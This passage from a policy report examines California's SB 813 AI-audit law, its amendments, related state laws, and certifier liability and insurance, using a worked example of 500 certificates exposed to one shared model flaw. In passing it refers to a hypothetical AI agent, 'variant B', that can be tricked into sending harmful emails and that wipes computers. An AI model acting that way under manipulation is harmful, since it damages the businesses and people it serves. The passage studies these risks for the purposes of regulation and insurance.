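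The committee persuaded the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, to weaken the protection. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the May 2025 version only presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, and a claimant could rebut this with evidence. This helped developers much less than it sounds, because anyone suing for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway.

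The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's main provisions as of January 2026. They no longer included the presumption but now included a state commission on AI standards. Lawmakers removed the commission on 24 August, in amendments that the software industry group BSA welcomed, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the remaining bill on 9 September.

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes a voluntary audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm. State-designated auditors, called "independent verification organizations," may accept payment from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The audits examine the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. A good result is therefore weak evidence that variant B can't be tricked into sending harmful emails.

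Other 2026 measures regulate audits without offering protection in return. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered people from conducting these audits starting in 2029. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that Illinois now requires audits of the largest developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the Illinois rules in more detail, along with a draft federal bill. Virginia lawmakers have asked a commission to recommend how to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

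| Law or bill | Legal protection for the developer | Assessor's duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Full defence to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | Follow its own approved plan and withdraw certificates from AI that falls short | Replaced |
| California SB 813, May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care, which evidence can overcome | The same, plus rules on conflicts of interest | Replaced |
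| California SB 813, as enacted | A court can take the audit into account | Stay independent, document its work and report every year | Signed 9 September 2026, with criteria for assessors due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | None apparent | Register, and meet standards of independence, transparency and integrity | Signed 9 September 2026, with the registry due by 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | None in the audit provisions | Audit each year to accepted standards, report departures from the law and disclose conflicts of interest | Signed July 2026 |
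| Virginia HB 797 | None yet | None yet | Enacted, with a licensing bill expected in early 2027 |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | None in the audit provisions | Hold a federal licence and verify large developers' compliance twice a year | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

### Is the trade a good one?

Supporters of the original SB 813 argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulators. Independent experts could update their standards more quickly, and companies would gain legal clarity by following them. Companies also need a reason to volunteer. After the protection had gone, the trade group TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". (Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.)

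The judiciary committee thought that customers' trust might be enough of an incentive without immunity. It objected that immunity would give certified companies no reason to keep looking for dangers. Deployers might avoid looking, since knowing about a problem could make an accident count as intentional misconduct. Certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. A company that expected $2 million in claims each year would be strongly tempted, because a $40,000 certificate could save it nearly all of that.

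The Consumer Attorneys of California made the more modest objection that courts can already consider whether a company followed a good standard, so a careful company doesn't need a special defence. They also argued that injured people shouldn't lose their claims if the standard turns out to be poor. The law California finally passed is close to this position.

Test quality is also a problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. That is a strong reason not to let passing a test settle a lawsuit, but a weaker objection to California's final rule, which lets a claimant explain to the court why the test was bad.

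Opponents of the original version of SB 813 have the better argument, mainly because it protected the developer without making anyone else responsible. A fairer law would limit the developer's liability only for failures the certifier had tested for, and make the certifier pay if it had tested carelessly. This would work only if certifiers had enough money to pay. California's business groups have said that AI auditors should face legal consequences for negligence. Under SB 813 as enacted, the state can suspend or remove a designated auditor, but an injured person still has to rely on ordinary law.

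### One flaw in 500 certificates

Suppose a certification body issues 500 certificates a year at $40,000 each, earning $20 million, and all 500 certified agents use the same model. If a flaw in that model costs each deployment $200,000, the total loss is $100 million, or five years of the certification body's income.

If each agent had a 3% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the certification body would expect 15 failures a year, costing $3 million in total. It could cover that average loss with $6,000 from each fee. Losses would exceed $6 million in less than one year in a thousand.

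If all the failures come from one shared flaw, and the flaw has a 3% chance of appearing each year, the expected annual loss is still $3 million. But the certification body loses nothing in most years and $100 million in about one year out of 33. If it saved $3 million every year, it would need about 33 years to save $100 million, and the flaw could appear well before then.

The certification body probably relied on one set of model tests for all 500 certificates, so carelessness in those tests would affect every certificate, just as the flaw does. If the flaw has a trigger so rare that no competent laboratory would have found it, the body may owe nothing. The example also assumes that the body has to pay the whole loss. If the courts made it pay a fifth, it would owe $20 million, a full year's income.

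The certification body could limit the number of certificates that depend on one model. With 100 certificates on each of five models, a single flaw would cost $20 million, instead of $100 million if all 500 depended on one model. Flaws would appear more often, with at least one in about 14% of years, but the body would be more likely to survive each of them. The limit only works if the models fail independently, and models trained on similar data may share weaknesses. The body would also have to turn clients away whenever one model became very popular.

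### What insurance covers

Clyde & Co warns that one defect in a widely used model could produce claims from many insured businesses at once, and that nobody may notice the defect until the losses have spread. Insurers and their customers may then disagree about whether the claims come from one event or many.

Whether the 500 failures count as one event or 500 can change the certification body's share of the losses by tens of millions of dollars. Suppose each failure causes $200,000 in losses, and the body's insurance policy pays up to $10 million per event after the body has paid the first $100,000. If the failures are one event, the insurer pays $10 million and the body must pay the remaining $90 million. If they are 500 events, the insurer and the body each pay $100,000 per failure, or $50 million each. If the policy also has a limit of $10 million for the whole year, the body must pay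 $90 million either way.

AI losses can fall under ordinary insurance policies, including general liability, product liability, professional indemnity and cyber. Bird & Bird advises companies to check their policies for AI-related exclusions and gaps. A cyber policy might pay for the wiped computers in variant B but not for a burned hand, while a product liability policy might cover burns but exclude those caused by AI. Clyde & Co suggests separate AI insurance, or clauses that add AI to an existing policy. The ElevenLabs policy, which covers the actions of customers' voice agents, shows that insurers will sell such cover.

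Insurance could also give conditions of use more force. Clyde & Co expects insurers to look more closely at how well a company controls its AI, and a certificate is one way to show that control. If a retailer told its insurer that it ran variant A and then switched to variant B, the insurer might refuse to pay a claim, which would worry many retailers more than losing the certification mark.

A certification body needs insurance for its own mistakes, usually professional indemnity cover. It should check that an exclusion written for companies that use AI doesn't also remove cover for companies that assess it. The cover also has to last much longer than a 12-month certificate. In 2024, French courts were still ruling on what TÜV's auditors should have noticed in 2004. A certifier that shares in its clients' insurance losses, as AIUC may, could owe money even if no one accused it of careless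 testing. If it bore 10% of the $100 million loss, it would owe $10 million.

Buyers can estimate how much protection a certifier's insurance gives them if they know the policy's limit and how many certified agents use the same model as theirs. If 500 deployments failed and each failure cost the buyer $200,000, a policy with a $10 million limit would pay each buyer $20,000, a tenth of the loss.
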